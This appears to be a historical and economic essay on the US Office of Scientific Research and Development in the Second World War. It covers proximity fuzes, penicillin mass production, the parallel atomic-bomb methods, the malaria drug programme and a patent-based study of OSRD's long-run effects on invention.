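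That day Hill decided to move the guns to the coast, without asking his superiors. Shells with proximity fuzes were too dangerous to use inland, presumably because any that missed would explode when they came near the ground. On the coast they would fall into the sea. The heavy guns were in place four days later. Over the next six days, 204 of 473 bombs reached London, a worse result than in the week before the move, because the fighters now had less room.

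The guns then improved quickly. Rowland and Boyd report that in the last month of attacks, the guns destroyed 24 per cent of the bombs they engaged in the first week and 79 per cent in the final week. By Hill's count, 97 bombs approached England on 28 August and four reached London. Guns destroyed 65, fighters 23 and balloon cables 2.

Rowland and Boyd credit the fuze with most of this, noting that results improved as gunners fired more of the new shells. But almost everything else about the guns was changing too. From late June they were receiving SCR-584 radars and better predictors (the machines that calculated where to aim), which crews needed weeks of training to use. Heavy guns turned by electric power were replacing hand-operated ones. On the coast the radar picked up fewer stray echoes from the ground, and gunners no longer had to hold their fire whenever a British fighter was near.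 Hill wrote that the radar and predictors contributed "very largely" to the guns' success.

No published count separates V-1s shot down with each kind of fuze, so nobody can say how much of the rise from 24 to 79 per cent came from the proximity fuze. Its effect also depended on the new radars and predictors, because it did nothing for a shell that passed 200 feet from its target, and they made such misses less common. Time fuzes, however, wasted much of the accuracy that this equipment provided.

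### In the Ardennes

The Allies later used the fuze against V-1s aimed at the port of Antwerp, and by the end of 1944 the Combined Chiefs had lifted the ban on using it over land. The armies wanted it mainly for attacking soldiers on the ground. A shell that explodes on impact throws many of its fragments into the earth or over the heads of soldiers in foxholes. The ground reflects radio waves, as an aircraft does, so a howitzer shell with a proximity fuze exploded above the ground and sent fragments down into the foxholes. Gunners had previously needed a well-set time fuze to do this.

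The fuze became available to American field artillery in December 1944, just as the Germans attacked through the Ardennes. General George Patton wrote that "the new shell with the funny fuze is devastating", and prisoners said much the same. Field guns did not rely on radar to find their targets, so less of their effect could be due to other new equipment than on the English coast. But the evidence is weaker in one respect, because it consists of what generals and prisoners said, not a count of casualties from each kind of shell.

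## Penicillin

Infected wounds killed many soldiers whom surgeons could otherwise have saved, and CMR, OSRD's medical branch, discussed penicillin at one of its first meetings. Doctors already had the sulfa drugs, synthetic compounds that stopped many kinds of bacteria from growing, but these could be toxic and did not work where there was pus, which limited their use on battlefield wounds. Penicillin killed bacteria and seemed harmless to patients. But in 1941 nobody could make enough of it to treat more than a few people.

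### What the Oxford group had shown

In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, noticed that a mould, *Penicillium notatum*, had killed the bacteria around it on a culture plate. He could not extract the active substance from the broth in which the mould grew, and the broth soon lost its strength. He turned to other work.

Howard Florey, a pathologist, and Ernst Chain, a biochemist, took up the problem at the University of Oxford a decade later. According to the University of Oxford's *Penicillin and the Antibiotic Revolution*, Britain's Medical Research Council could spare them only £25, and the Rockefeller Foundation in New York gave them £1,500 for the first year. Their colleague Norman Heatley worked out how to extract penicillin in a stable form. On 25 May 1940 the group infected mice with bacteria and treated some of them with penicillin. The treated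 mice recovered. All four untreated mice were dead by 3.45 the next morning, according to Heatley's diary, which is quoted in the National WWII Museum's *Penicillin Fact Sheet* (2017).

The Oxford group began treating patients in January 1941. Costello (1966), in *Patents in the Antibiotic Industry*, drew on a 1958 Federal Trade Commission report and the group's own history, and found that the group gave the drug mainly to children, hoping they would need less of it. Penicillin helped some seriously ill patients after surgery and other drugs had failed, and it did not damage human tissue. The group treated too few patients to show which diseases it could cure or what dose doctors should give.

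The mould grew only on the surface of the broth, so the Oxford group needed many shallow vessels. Heatley used pie dishes, biscuit tins and hospital bedpans. Workers had to fill each vessel, add the mould, wait about ten days and drain off the broth, all for a tiny amount of the drug. The British company that Florey approached was too short of staff and supplies to do the research that mass production required. In the summer of 1941, he and Heatley went to the United States for help.

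### Getting more from the mould

On 14 July 1941 they reached the Department of Agriculture's Northern Regional Research Laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, which was looking for new uses for farm products. They met Robert Coghill, the head of its fermentation division, who knew nothing of the Oxford work. By the end of the afternoon he had promised full co-operation, according to Hektoen International (2024).

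Researchers measured penicillin in units based on how well it stopped bacteria growing. A million units, or about 0.6 grams of the pure drug, was roughly enough for one patient. Costello reports that in the early years, producing that much took about 210 litres of broth.

The first improvement came from corn steep liquor, a thick, nitrogen-rich waste product of local cornstarch production. The Peoria laboratory was already trying to find a use for it. Andrew Moyer, the laboratory's expert on feeding moulds, added it to the broth, and by 26 November 1941 he and Heatley had raised the yield tenfold, according to the Agricultural Research Service's *The Rescue of Penicillin*. Moyer then doubled that yield by adding milk sugar.

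Coghill had also suggested at the first meeting that the mould might grow throughout the liquid instead of only on top. In this method, called deep or submerged fermentation, workers pump air into the bottom of a closed tank and stir the broth, so mould anywhere in the tank can get oxygen and food. Companies could then replace thousands of small vessels with tanks of up to 10,000 gallons, which needed only a few skilled operators. According to Time's *Penicillin Production*, tanks also cut the mould's growing time from six days to three.

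Tanks were harder to run than dishes. Bacteria that got into the broth could destroy all its penicillin within three hours, and a company could lose thousands of gallons in a contaminated tank, compared with one flask of broth in a contaminated flask. The mould's fine branches also stopped making penicillin if they broke, so operators had to stir the broth without damaging them.

The laboratory also needed a better mould, and Fleming's type was rare. According to *The Discovery of Penicillin*, Charles Thom, the Department of Agriculture's leading expert on moulds, found only one other strain in his collection of 1,000 that made the drug. The researchers collected samples from around the world, but the best came from a mouldy cantaloupe in Peoria. This strain, *Penicillium chrysogenum*, made six times as much penicillin as Fleming's. Scientists at the University of Wisconsin and elsewhere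 helped find and develop strains that produced still more.

Multiplying the tenfold, twofold and sixfold gains gives a 120-fold improvement. This is only a rough estimate because the gains came from separate experiments, but Coghill told chemists in June 1944 that his laboratory's methods had sped up production 150-fold.

Even then the broth was extremely weak. Time reported that it contained two to six parts of pure penicillin per 100,000, so a million units still took 10 to 30 litres. Costello, citing the Federal Trade Commission, puts the volume needed at half a litre by 1945. That would be at least a twentyfold improvement in about a year, so it probably describes the best results rather than the average factory's.

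The penicillin then had to be extracted from the broth. According to a 1944 Squibb advertisement reproduced in the National Library of Medicine's *Making Yellow Magic*, the liquid had to be concentrated more than 30,000 times, which fits Time's figures. Chemists acidified the broth to make the penicillin move into a solvent that does not mix with water, then drew it back out into clean water. Acid also destroys penicillin, so they had to work fast or keep the liquid cold. Research papers reprinted in Surendranath College's *Penicillin Production by microorganisms* (2021) describe one such process that worked at room temperature because it kept the drug in acid so briefly. It recovered only 35 to 50 per cent of the penicillin, and the product was a little over half pure.

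### Who did the work

Scientists in Peoria made most of the early improvements in yield, with a little money from CMR. The Department of Agriculture patented the deep-tank process and licensed it free to any qualified company.

CMR's main job was to persuade companies to take part. Its chairman, A. N. Richards, promised Florey his help in 1941, although CMR existed to pay for research and making more penicillin was mostly a production problem. In October Bush met research directors from Merck, Pfizer, Squibb and Lederle. Three of the companies would not commit to sharing information, while Merck was willing but worried that sharing would break the antitrust laws (Sampat 2022, *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation*). At a second meeting in December, Merck offered to share if the Justice Department agreed, and the others promised regular reports that CMR could circulate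 at its discretion. The companies also received copies of the government's patent application for the deep-tank process.

Some of the companies already had useful experience. Pfizer had made citric acid from another mould since 1919, according to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*. Merck had begun its own studies of penicillin in 1939, and Pfizer had supported research at Columbia University since 1940.

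The four companies paid for their own work on natural penicillin instead of taking OSRD contracts. Sampat suggests that they disliked CMR's usual short-form patent clause or feared government control. They still had reasons to invest, including patriotism and the fear of falling behind competitors. They could also patent ways of making penicillin, though not penicillin itself, which was a known substance, and the government paid prices that covered costs and left a profit.

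Accounts differ on how freely the companies shared what they learned. *Alexander Fleming*, a later review of the drug's history, credits an unprecedented free exchange of information with speeding up manufacture, but the people in charge at the time described a more limited exchange. Merck and Squibb agreed in 1942 to exchange all their research and production information. Sampat writes that Pfizer joined them that year, but in August 1943 Richards told Bush that Pfizer was sharing with Merck only "to some extent" and was still considering whether to share with Squibb. Bush complained that the companies had co-operated only "after a fashion", though he thought it unfair to make them give their methods to newcomers who had borne none of the cost. Albert Elder, who ran the War Production Board's penicillin programme, later wrote that a free exchange would have brought faster progress. Bush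 and Elder had reason to be impatient because they wanted more output, but they also saw the reports that companies sent in.

The War Production Board, which controlled scarce materials and equipment, took charge of expanding production. *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) reports that the board corresponded with 175 possible producers and worked with 20, chosen for their staff and experience of fermentation and similar work. The board gave them equipment, technical advice and some money. According to BusinessWeek's *Push for Penicillin* (1943), it had won a top priority rating for new penicillin plants by early September 1943. Without that rating, a company could wait a long time for steel tanks and pumps.

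Most companies paid for their own penicillin plants. Swann (1983), in *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*, cites the Federal Trade Commission's finding that of 19 companies, thirteen built plants entirely at their own expense, four relied entirely on government help, and two combined the two. Time's *20th Century Seer* (1944) counted 21 manufacturers, but two of those were Canadian. Even the companies that used their own money got some public help, because the government let them write off part of the cost quickly against tax.

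The plants cost about $20 million. Costello estimated that the British research that turned Fleming's discovery into a usable drug had cost about $75,000.

### Testing it on patients

While penicillin was scarce, the companies let CMR decide who received it for trials. They gave CMR the drug free at first and later sold it at cost. CMR spent about 8 per cent of its budget, or a little under $2 million, buying it.

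Chester Keefer, a Boston physician, chaired the National Research Council committee that distributed penicillin. Hospitals received it free, and in return their doctors had to send detailed reports on every patient. A few recognized experts did the first studies. By June 1943, Time reported, Keefer was supplying 22 groups of doctors. According to Gross and Sampat, the committee eventually received reports on more than 10,000 patients. The Army ran its own trials on wounded men at hospitals in Utah and New York.

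The Army Service Forces' *ASF Monthly Report, Section 7, Health* (31 May 1943) says that Army doctors gave penicillin to men with long-standing bone infections, infected fractures and old burns that the sulfa drugs had not cured, and found that it had remarkable healing powers. Men with chronic gonorrhoea went back to duty within days. Keefer's system relied on case reports and did not compare treated patients with similar patients who went without the drug, so it could not measure precisely how many lives penicillin saved. But many of the patients had been ill for a long time and other treatments had failed, so few were likely to have recovered by chance just after receiving penicillin.

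CMR could also show the trial results to companies, which were reluctant to build plants for a drug that might prove disappointing.

### Output, price and patients

Early production was tiny. Keefer recalled that by the spring of 1942 the country had made only enough penicillin to treat one patient adequately. According to Time magazine, the supply for the winter of 1942 was enough for about 50. Gross and Sampat, using Baxter's figures, put output at 10 million units a month in 1941 and 40 million in 1942. The 1941 output would have treated ten patients a month, so the figure cannot be right if Keefer's memory was even roughly correct.

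Their figure for December 1943, 425 million units, almost certainly belongs to the middle of that year. Time reported that factories made 100 billion units in May 1944, 250 times as much as a year before, which puts output in May 1943 at 400 million. HistoryNet gives a total of 21 billion for 1943, but twelve months at 425 million would come to only about 5 billion. It also reports that factories made as much in July 1943 as in the previous six months together, so output in December must have been at least 3 billion for the year to reach 21 billion. The Army's Surgeon General told BusinessWeek that autumn that the country could treat a few hundred cases a week, which would already have taken more than a billion units a month.

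The table below uses the corrected date and converts output and price at a million units per patient.

| | Output in the month | Patients it could treat | Price per 100,000 units | Cost of the drug per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1943 | about 400 million units | 400 | $20 | $200 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion units | 117,500 | about $3.50 | $35 |
| June 1945 | nearly 650 billion units | nearly 650,000 | under $1 | under $10 |

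Prices for 1944 ranged from $2.85 to $10 per 100,000 units, depending on the manufacturer. The price kept falling after the war. According to the Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin*, a dose that cost $20 in July 1943 cost 55 cents three years later.

The June 1945 output would have treated about 650,000 people with severe blood poisoning or more than four million with gonorrhoea. These estimates use the doses Time gave, a million units for severe blood poisoning and 150,000 for gonorrhoea.

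Penicillin was scarce in 1943, when the 21 billion units produced would have treated only about 21,000 people. That spring the Army agreed to buy 150 million units a week, which was more than all the country's factories were making. The Army Service Forces reported at the end of May that there was only enough for experiments. Civilian hospitals could buy limited amounts from the middle of 1944, when Time reported that production was still far behind demand because doctors kept discovering new uses. The government rationed the drug until 1945. Gross and Sampat wrote in 2022 that there was enough penicillin for Allied troops and civilians by 1943, but their 2025 paper gives later dates that fit this record, with enough for the military by 1944 and for civilians by 1945.

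The supply of penicillin was ample for the invasion of Normandy in June 1944. Jain (2025), in *A Case Study in Scientific Coordination*, estimates that 100,000 Allied soldiers were treated with it between D-Day and the German surrender. At a million units each, treating them would have taken less than the output of June 1944 alone. By then the Army was receiving 85 per cent of American penicillin, so either the estimate is too low or most of the drug went to other theatres, other illnesses and stockpiles.

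### The attempt to make it without mould

CMR also supported research on synthesizing penicillin chemically, which its leaders at first thought more likely than fermentation to produce large amounts. This hope was reasonable because chemists had recently learned to make a B vitamin more cheaply than it could be extracted from natural sources, and Merck expected the same to happen with penicillin. The Army Service Forces expected a successful synthesis to solve the supply problem quickly.

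Several companies were already working on synthesis at their own expense. In the autumn of 1943 OSRD tried to bring their work together under contract. Swann found that on 17 November Bush invited the chemist Hans Clarke to head a committee of three to recommend which organizations should take part. The committee's recommendations are dated 19 November, three days before Coghill, one of its members, formally accepted his place. Nine companies, two universities and the Peoria laboratory eventually took part.

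The contracts had unusual patent terms because the companies had started before OSRD and wanted to protect their earlier work. They reported their findings to OSRD, which passed general information on to the other contractors. The government received a free licence for military use and could require a patent's owner to license other contractors for a reasonable royalty. Bush would decide who owned inventions that came out of the shared information. Costello notes that the nine companies took no government money under these contracts, and suggests that they may have wanted a stronger claim to any patents and expected to recover the cost through the price of penicillin.

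The chemists had to work out the structure of the molecule before they could build it. Published work had reported that penicillin contained no sulphur, and Swann suggests that the Oxford and Squibb groups may have ignored signs of it for that reason. Squibb's chemists found the sulphur in 1943. The British and American groups also shared information poorly, and all of them were short of pure penicillin for experiments. Some chemists had promised results within months, but no practical synthesis appeared during the war. CMR closed the programme once natural penicillin was plentiful.

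Some historians think the search for a synthetic penicillin also slowed production of the natural drug. Gross and Sampat repeat a claim that companies hesitated to build fermentation plants because a successful synthesis would have made the plants worthless. Costello blamed patents, because a company could patent a synthetic penicillin and the method of making it, while the government already held key patents on deep fermentation. He pointed out that four companies had the government's method in December 1941, but that civilian hospitals could not buy the drug for another two and a half years.

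The fear that synthesis would make fermentation plants obsolete was reasonable, since Merck expected the same. But other causes explain much of the delay. The cantaloupe strain came only after the spring of 1942, companies had to learn to keep large tanks free of bacteria, and the War Production Board had to find the equipment. Production was rising very fast by the time OSRD signed the synthesis contracts. Merck and Pfizer, which both joined the synthesis programme, built two of the three largest penicillin plants. If fear of synthesis held companies back, it probably did so mainly in 1942 and early 1943.

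Chemists used the results after the war. John Sheehan, who had worked on penicillin at Merck, moved to MIT and was a leading figure in the research that produced a general method of synthesis in the 1950s. That work led to the semisynthetic penicillins, which chemists make by attaching different groups of atoms to the core of the natural molecule. Mould in fermentation tanks still produces the core.

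## Atomic fission and malaria: two searches among many options

CMR backed two routes to penicillin because nobody knew in 1941 which would succeed. Two other OSRD programmes took this approach much further. The atomic programme pursued five ways of making the explosive material for a bomb, and the malaria programme tested thousands of compounds in search of a drug.

### The slow start on fission

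In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. The split, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. By March 1940 American physicists had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235, which makes up only about one part in 140 of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically identical, so engineers could separate them only by their weight difference of about 1 per cent.

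Early in 1941, researchers at Berkeley identified an alternative, plutonium. It forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor, which physicists then called a pile. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it from the uranium.

Roosevelt had set up a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him that Germany might build a bomb. The committee spent its first money, $6,000, in February 1940. NDRC took over the committee that June, but private foundations still paid for most of the research. By early 1941 Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who recruited for the Rad Lab, was pressing for faster work. Karl Compton warned Bush that Briggs was too slow and that the British were ahead.

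Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent review. Arthur Compton, a Chicago physicist and Karl's brother, chaired it. Gross and Sampat describe the reviewers as physicists not deeply involved in fission research. But *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), a history for the US Department of Energy, lists Lawrence among them, so the review was not entirely independent. In May 1941 the reviewers recommended a "strongly intensified effort" but expected no bomb before 1945. Briggs used their report to ask for three times as much money, still only a few hundred thousand dollars. Bush wanted better evidence that the work would matter in the coming war, and a second review in July did not provide it.

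A report by Britain's MAUD Committee changed Bush's mind within days. The committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb small enough for existing aircraft to carry, and that one could be ready in about two years. On 9 October Bush described the findings to Roosevelt and stressed how uncertain they were. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible, but to come back for permission before going beyond research and development. Conant announced an all-out effort on 6 December, the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

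The reviewers who had disappointed Bush forecast the bomb's timing more accurately than the MAUD Committee did. The first bomb exploded in a test on 16 July 1945, about two years later than the committee had thought possible.

### Five methods at once

According to Smyth, Conant told Bush in May 1942 that five methods of making bomb material were about equally likely to succeed. Three separated uranium-235, and two made plutonium.

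| Method | How it worked | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Spun uranium gas so that the heavier atoms moved outwards | Dropped in November 1942 because parts kept failing |
| Gaseous diffusion | Forced the gas through a barrier with millions of tiny holes, which lighter molecules pass more easily | Went to a full-scale plant |
| Electromagnetic separation | Sent charged atoms through a magnetic field, which bent the paths of lighter ones more | Went to a full-scale plant |
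| Graphite pile | Used graphite to slow neutrons, which kept a chain reaction going in natural uranium and made plutonium | Went to full-scale reactors |
| Heavy-water pile | Used heavy water instead of graphite | Dropped in 1943 |

Taking all five methods to production would commit the government to about $500 million. Conant thought this was justified because some methods would prove faster than others, and nobody could tell which. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes his warning that by discarding any of them "one may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously". He thought unforeseen delays could separate the methods by six months or a year. American scientists also feared that Germany was ahead, though German scientists were little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning.

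In June 1942 Bush and Conant warned Roosevelt that rapid progress on the atomic project would take scientists and scarce materials from other war work. He approved the plan anyway, and the Army began to organize construction. General Leslie Groves took charge of the Army's side of the project in September.

On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction, in a graphite pile that produced half a watt. Gross and Sampat report that this pile would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. The Army had already decided to build full-scale plants for the three remaining methods without waiting for pilot plants.

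OSRD handed its fission research contracts to the Army on 1 May 1943. By then it had spent about $19 million through more than 100 contracts with nearly 50 contractors. The Army's Manhattan Project eventually spent about $2.2 billion, so OSRD paid less than 1 per cent of the bomb's cost.

### The search for a malaria drug

Malaria threatened Allied armies across the Pacific, Asia and the Mediterranean. The standard drug, quinine, came from cinchona bark, and the United States lost nearly all its supply when Japan seized Java in 1942.

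A German company had sold a substitute, atabrine, since 1932, but it stained the skin yellow and upset the stomach, and soldiers were reluctant to take it. American firms made atabrine by a slightly different process, so nobody knew whether the drug or the process caused the side effects. CMR paid for research on that question and also looked for a better drug. Slater (2004), in *Malaria Chemotherapy and the “Kaleidoscopic” Organisation of Biomedical Research*, calls the programme arguably the largest biomedical research effort of the first half of the twentieth century. *Time* put its cost at $7 million over four years, more than a quarter of the value of the contracts OSRD authorized for all medical research.

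Researchers first tested compounds against malaria in birds, then checked the promising ones for toxicity in larger animals such as dogs and monkeys, and tried a few on people. Gross and Sampat report that CMR supported work on more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in humans, or about one for every 175 tested in animals. In *Pitfalls in a Discovery*, Coatney (1962), who was on the board that co-ordinated the programme, puts the number screened at about 16,000.

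Human trials limited how quickly researchers could test malaria drugs. According to the Board for the Coordination of Malarial Studies' *Bulletin on Malaria Research* (1945), a rough test of one drug took about six patients and 30 days, and a comparison of two similar drugs took 30 patients and 90 days. Researchers deliberately infected some subjects. CMR's contractors also ran some tests on prisoners and people in institutions, who could not easily refuse.

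Only chemical and drug companies could supply compounds in such numbers, and they did not want to give away commercial secrets. CMR therefore let them submit compounds in confidence, under different categories of protection. The companies accepted the terms in November 1942. A survey office at Johns Hopkins University numbered each compound, collected the test results and circulated reports. William Mansfield Clark, who led the programme, wanted to protect the companies' interests, while Bush and Richards wanted more disclosure. Many companies never signed formal contracts, perhaps because they disliked the short-form patent clause, but the final survey still covered compounds from more than 100 firms and institutions.

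### How chloroquine was lost and found

Coatney's account shows both the value of the confidential terms and the weakness of a search this large. The German company Bayer made chloroquine in 1934 but abandoned it as too toxic, and developed a close relative called Sontochin. Bayer's American partner, the Winthrop Chemical Company, made a little Sontochin in 1940. In January 1941 a Rockefeller Foundation researcher found that it worked against malaria in canaries. Winthrop kept the result to itself for almost two years, then gave the data to the survey office within a month of accepting the terms.

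In January 1943 a panel of pharmacologists agreed that the compound deserved more work. Its chairman then misread the chemical structure, mistook the compound for a different type of drug, and told the survey office that no further study was necessary. The data stayed in the files. In May a French doctor who had tested Sontochin in Tunisia gave the US Army 5,000 tablets and his clinical records. Chemists worked out the structure that September, and by November the board knew that it was the same compound, a discovery whose effect Coatney recalled as "havoc bordering on hysteria".

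By then researchers had reached the same chemical family by another route. In the spring of 1943 the chemist Kenneth Blanchard, who knew of a Winthrop patent and Russian research on the family, won support to make a group of compounds that included chloroquine. He and Clark asked Winthrop to make chloroquine that November. By the middle of 1944 researchers had evidence that it worked in people and had a wide margin of safety. The board named it the drug of choice in December 1945, four months after the fighting ended. Coatney thought the misreading had wasted valuable time, but nobody can say how much sooner chloroquine would otherwise have been ready.

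The armed forces used atabrine instead. James Shannon, a physician in the programme, found that a large first dose made the drug much more effective. By 1943 the researchers had judged it safe, and General Douglas MacArthur insisted that his troops take it. Malaria cases fell sharply by 1944, though mosquito control probably also helped. The programme's main contribution during the war was therefore working out how to use an existing drug.

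### Why parallel attempts buy speed

Suppose that each method has a chance *p* of working and that the methods succeed or fail independently. One method fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one works is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each method has a 30 per cent chance and takes a year to try, the results are as follows.

| Methods tried together | Chance that at least one works within a year |
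|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 5 | 83% |

Trying the five methods one after another would give the same 83 per cent chance of success but could take five years. It would cost less, because work could stop at the first success. On average, it would take about 2.8 attempts instead of five. In this example, parallel work costs nearly twice as much and saves up to four years.

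Each extra method adds less to the chance of success than the one before. The second adds 21 percentage points, and the fifth adds seven. According to Lenfle, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, concluded in the 1950s that the benefit of adding another attempt falls quickly after three or four. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, favoured trying several methods at once when the advance sought was large, the best route was very uncertain, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. OSRD's early atomic research met all three conditions. The Army went much further by building full-scale plants for several methods, which made sense only if time mattered far more than money.

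The same formula applies to malaria, with a very small *p* and a very large *n*. If each compound had one chance in 5,000 of being a better drug, testing 1,000 would have given an 18 per cent chance of finding one, and testing 14,000 a 94 per cent chance.

These figures are too optimistic if one cause can make several attempts fail together. All five atomic methods would have failed if a bomb needed more material than a factory could make. In October 1942 scientists told Groves that their estimate of the amount needed might be wrong by a factor of ten. If there had been only an even chance that a bomb was practical, the five methods together would have had a 42 per cent chance of success, and adding more methods could not have raised it above 50 per cent.

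Many of the malaria compounds were close chemical relatives, so if one failed, another was likely to fail too. They also went through the same bird tests, which could mislead: one family of compounds prevented malaria very well in birds but had no comparable effect in people. In 1943 and 1944 the programme concentrated on a few active families, hoping that a drug that strongly suppressed malaria would also cure vivax, the relapsing type. Chloroquine suppressed vivax but did not cure it, so the board had to change direction again.

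Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, argue that parallel research need not be wasteful, but that similar projects tend to succeed together and so duplicate one another. They also point out that when a problem has only one right solution and nobody knows which, one method's failure makes the others more likely to work. Trying several methods is then worth more than the formula suggests.

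The bomb project also showed that methods that fail on their own can work in combination. By the spring of 1944 no separation method was enriching uranium enough. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, suggested using thermal diffusion, which Briggs's committee had rejected in 1940, to enrich the uranium slightly before it went to the other plants. By April 1945 the Army was running uranium through thermal diffusion, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation in turn. The formula leaves out this possibility because it counts each method as either a success or a failure.

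### What came in time

OSRD's programmes started at very different distances from a usable result.

| Programme | What already existed | What was missing | When it came into use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave radar | The cavity magnetron | Complete sets and factories | 1942 |
| Atabrine | A drug already on sale | A safe, effective dose | 1943 |
| Natural penicillin | The mould and a few successful treatments | Large-scale production | 1943 to 1944 |
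| Atomic bomb | The discovery of fission | Bomb material and a working design | August 1945 |
| Chloroquine | A compound discarded in Germany | Recognition of its value, and trials | After the war |
| Synthetic penicillin | Small amounts of the natural drug | The molecule's structure and a way to build it | After the war |

The programmes that helped during most of the war began with something that already worked on a small scale. Bush looked for this kind of readiness, and he preferred the bomb to advanced rockets because he thought it was more likely to be finished in time, although Germany was firing long-range rockets at London by September 1944.

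The bomb is the exception in the table, and it nearly came too late. It was ready only after the surrender of Germany, whose atomic programme had worried the scientists. The Army saved time by building factories while the research continued. Malaria researchers could save less time this way because they had to wait to see whether patients recovered or relapsed. Chloroquine became the standard malaria drug in much of the world, but not in time to help soldiers in 1943.

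### The trouble with famous successes

Dasgupta and Maskin note that historians of science seldom report failed attempts, partly because the records are poor. This makes any research strategy look better than it was. If ten programmes each had a 30 per cent chance of success, about three would succeed, and a history that covered only those three would make the strategy look as if it had always worked.

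Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union also ran wartime atomic programmes, and none had a bomb by 1945. Even the American project came close to failure in 1944. Besides having trouble with uranium, its scientists discovered that the simpler bomb design, which fired one piece of material into another like a shell from a gun, would not work with plutonium. They succeeded with a second design, which used explosives to crush a ball of plutonium.

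Counting failures can also mislead. The centrifuge was reasonable to try even though the project dropped it, and nearly all of the 14,000 malaria compounds were bound to fail. A fair judgement would compare the cost of a whole search, including its dead ends, with the value of what it found and how soon it found it. Gross and Sampat chose radar, fission, penicillin and malaria to illustrate how OSRD worked. All four led to something famous, so these cases cannot show how often OSRD's other programmes succeeded.

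## Effects on where and what Americans invented

Measuring OSRD's effect on American invention as a whole requires a list of all its contracts, including those that led nowhere, and a way to compare the places that did the work with places that did not. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, built such a list from the agency's files. They concluded that wartime research set off decades of growth in patenting in the places and fields that OSRD had funded most heavily, and that it turned American invention towards electronics and communications. The article appeared in the *American Economic Review* three years after the working paper, and some of its numbers changed between the two versions.

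### Contracts, patents and clusters

In the September 2022 revision of their working paper, the economists Gross and Sampat counted OSRD's contracts using its index cards, which the National Archives hold. They left out cancelled contracts and purely administrative ones, such as office leases, and found 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors, worth $462 million in all. Stewart put the contractors' spending at about $457 million by the end of November 1945, so the list is probably close to complete.

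OSRD also kept a card for each invention its contractors reported. The cards and a few related records cover 7,910 inventions, which led to 3,382 patent applications and 2,659 granted patents. Gross and Sampat added 104 patents that had branched off from those applications and 374 from a list of Manhattan Project patents, for a total of 3,137.

The study measures OSRD's presence in a place by the patents from its contracts rather than by dollars, because the contract files give only a contractor's main address. New Jersey received less than 3 per cent of the contract money, but its inventors produced 18 per cent of the patents, probably because companies with head offices in New York did much of their research across the river. The study therefore offers little evidence on medicine, where patents were rare.

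The economists Gross and Sampat linked OSRD's patents to all of the roughly 2.8 million patents the United States granted from 1920 to 1979. They needed to know the county where each inventor lived, which the Patent Office did not record electronically until 1976. Three earlier datasets contained locations extracted by computer from the text of old patents, but any two of them agreed on only about 80 per cent of patents. Gross and Sampat kept only patents for which at least two of the three gave the same county. When they checked this method against patents they had located by hand, it was right 98 or 99 per cent of the time when all three datasets agreed and 90 to 93 per cent of the time when only two did.

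To learn which later patents the government had funded, the researchers also transcribed nearly 128,000 index cards that the Patent Office had kept since 1944 to record the government's rights in inventions. For most of the period, the cards more than double the number of government-funded patents found by searching the patents themselves.

The study's basic unit is the technology cluster, one county paired with one field of technology, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. A cluster's OSRD rate is the share of its patents filed from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD funded, and this rate varied widely across clusters.

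| Technology cluster | OSRD patents | OSRD rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and X-ray technology, Alameda County, California (Berkeley) | 56 | 68.3% |
| Communications, Middlesex County, Massachusetts (Cambridge) | 216 | 45.5% |
| Measuring and testing, Monroe County, New York (Rochester) | 22 | 20.0% |
| Communications, Mercer County, New Jersey (Princeton) | 37 | 14.3% |
| Measuring and testing, Los Angeles County, California | 9 | 3.5% |

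OSRD's patents were concentrated in subjects that American inventors had rarely worked on before the war. Radar made up 6.6 per cent of them, compared with 0.2 per cent of all patents from 1933 to 1940. Through OSRD and the armed services' own programmes, the government paid for almost one in eight of the country's patented inventions at the height of the war, according to ITIF's *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023), a think tank's summary of the study.

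### The equation

Gross and Sampat estimated the following equation for the years 1930 to 1970:

ln(Patents_ict) = Σ βₜ × ln(OSRD rate_ic) × Yearₜ + α_ic + δₜ + ε_ict

The letter *i* stands for the county, *c* for the field of technology and *t* for the year, so *ic* identifies a cluster. The terms have these meanings:

- ln(Patents_ict) is the natural logarithm of the number of patents that inventors in the cluster filed that year. Logarithms turn proportional differences into equal steps, so growth from 10 patents to 20 counts the same as growth from 100 to 200.
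- ln(OSRD rate_ic) is the logarithm of the cluster's OSRD rate, which stays the same in every year.
- Yearₜ equals one in year *t* and zero in all other years. It gives each year from 1931 to 1970 its own coefficient, βₜ, and leaves 1930 as the baseline.
- α_ic is a constant for each cluster. It absorbs anything permanent about the place and field, such as a good university or a large local company.
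- δₜ is a constant for each year. It absorbs changes that affected all clusters alike, such as a national boom.
- ε_ict is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The equation measures each cluster's growth from its own starting point, removes the national trend, and tests whether the remaining growth was faster where the OSRD rate was higher. The coefficient βₜ measures how much faster. If βₜ is zero in the 1930s and positive in the 1960s, heavily and lightly funded clusters grew at similar rates before the war, but the heavily funded ones had grown more by the 1960s.

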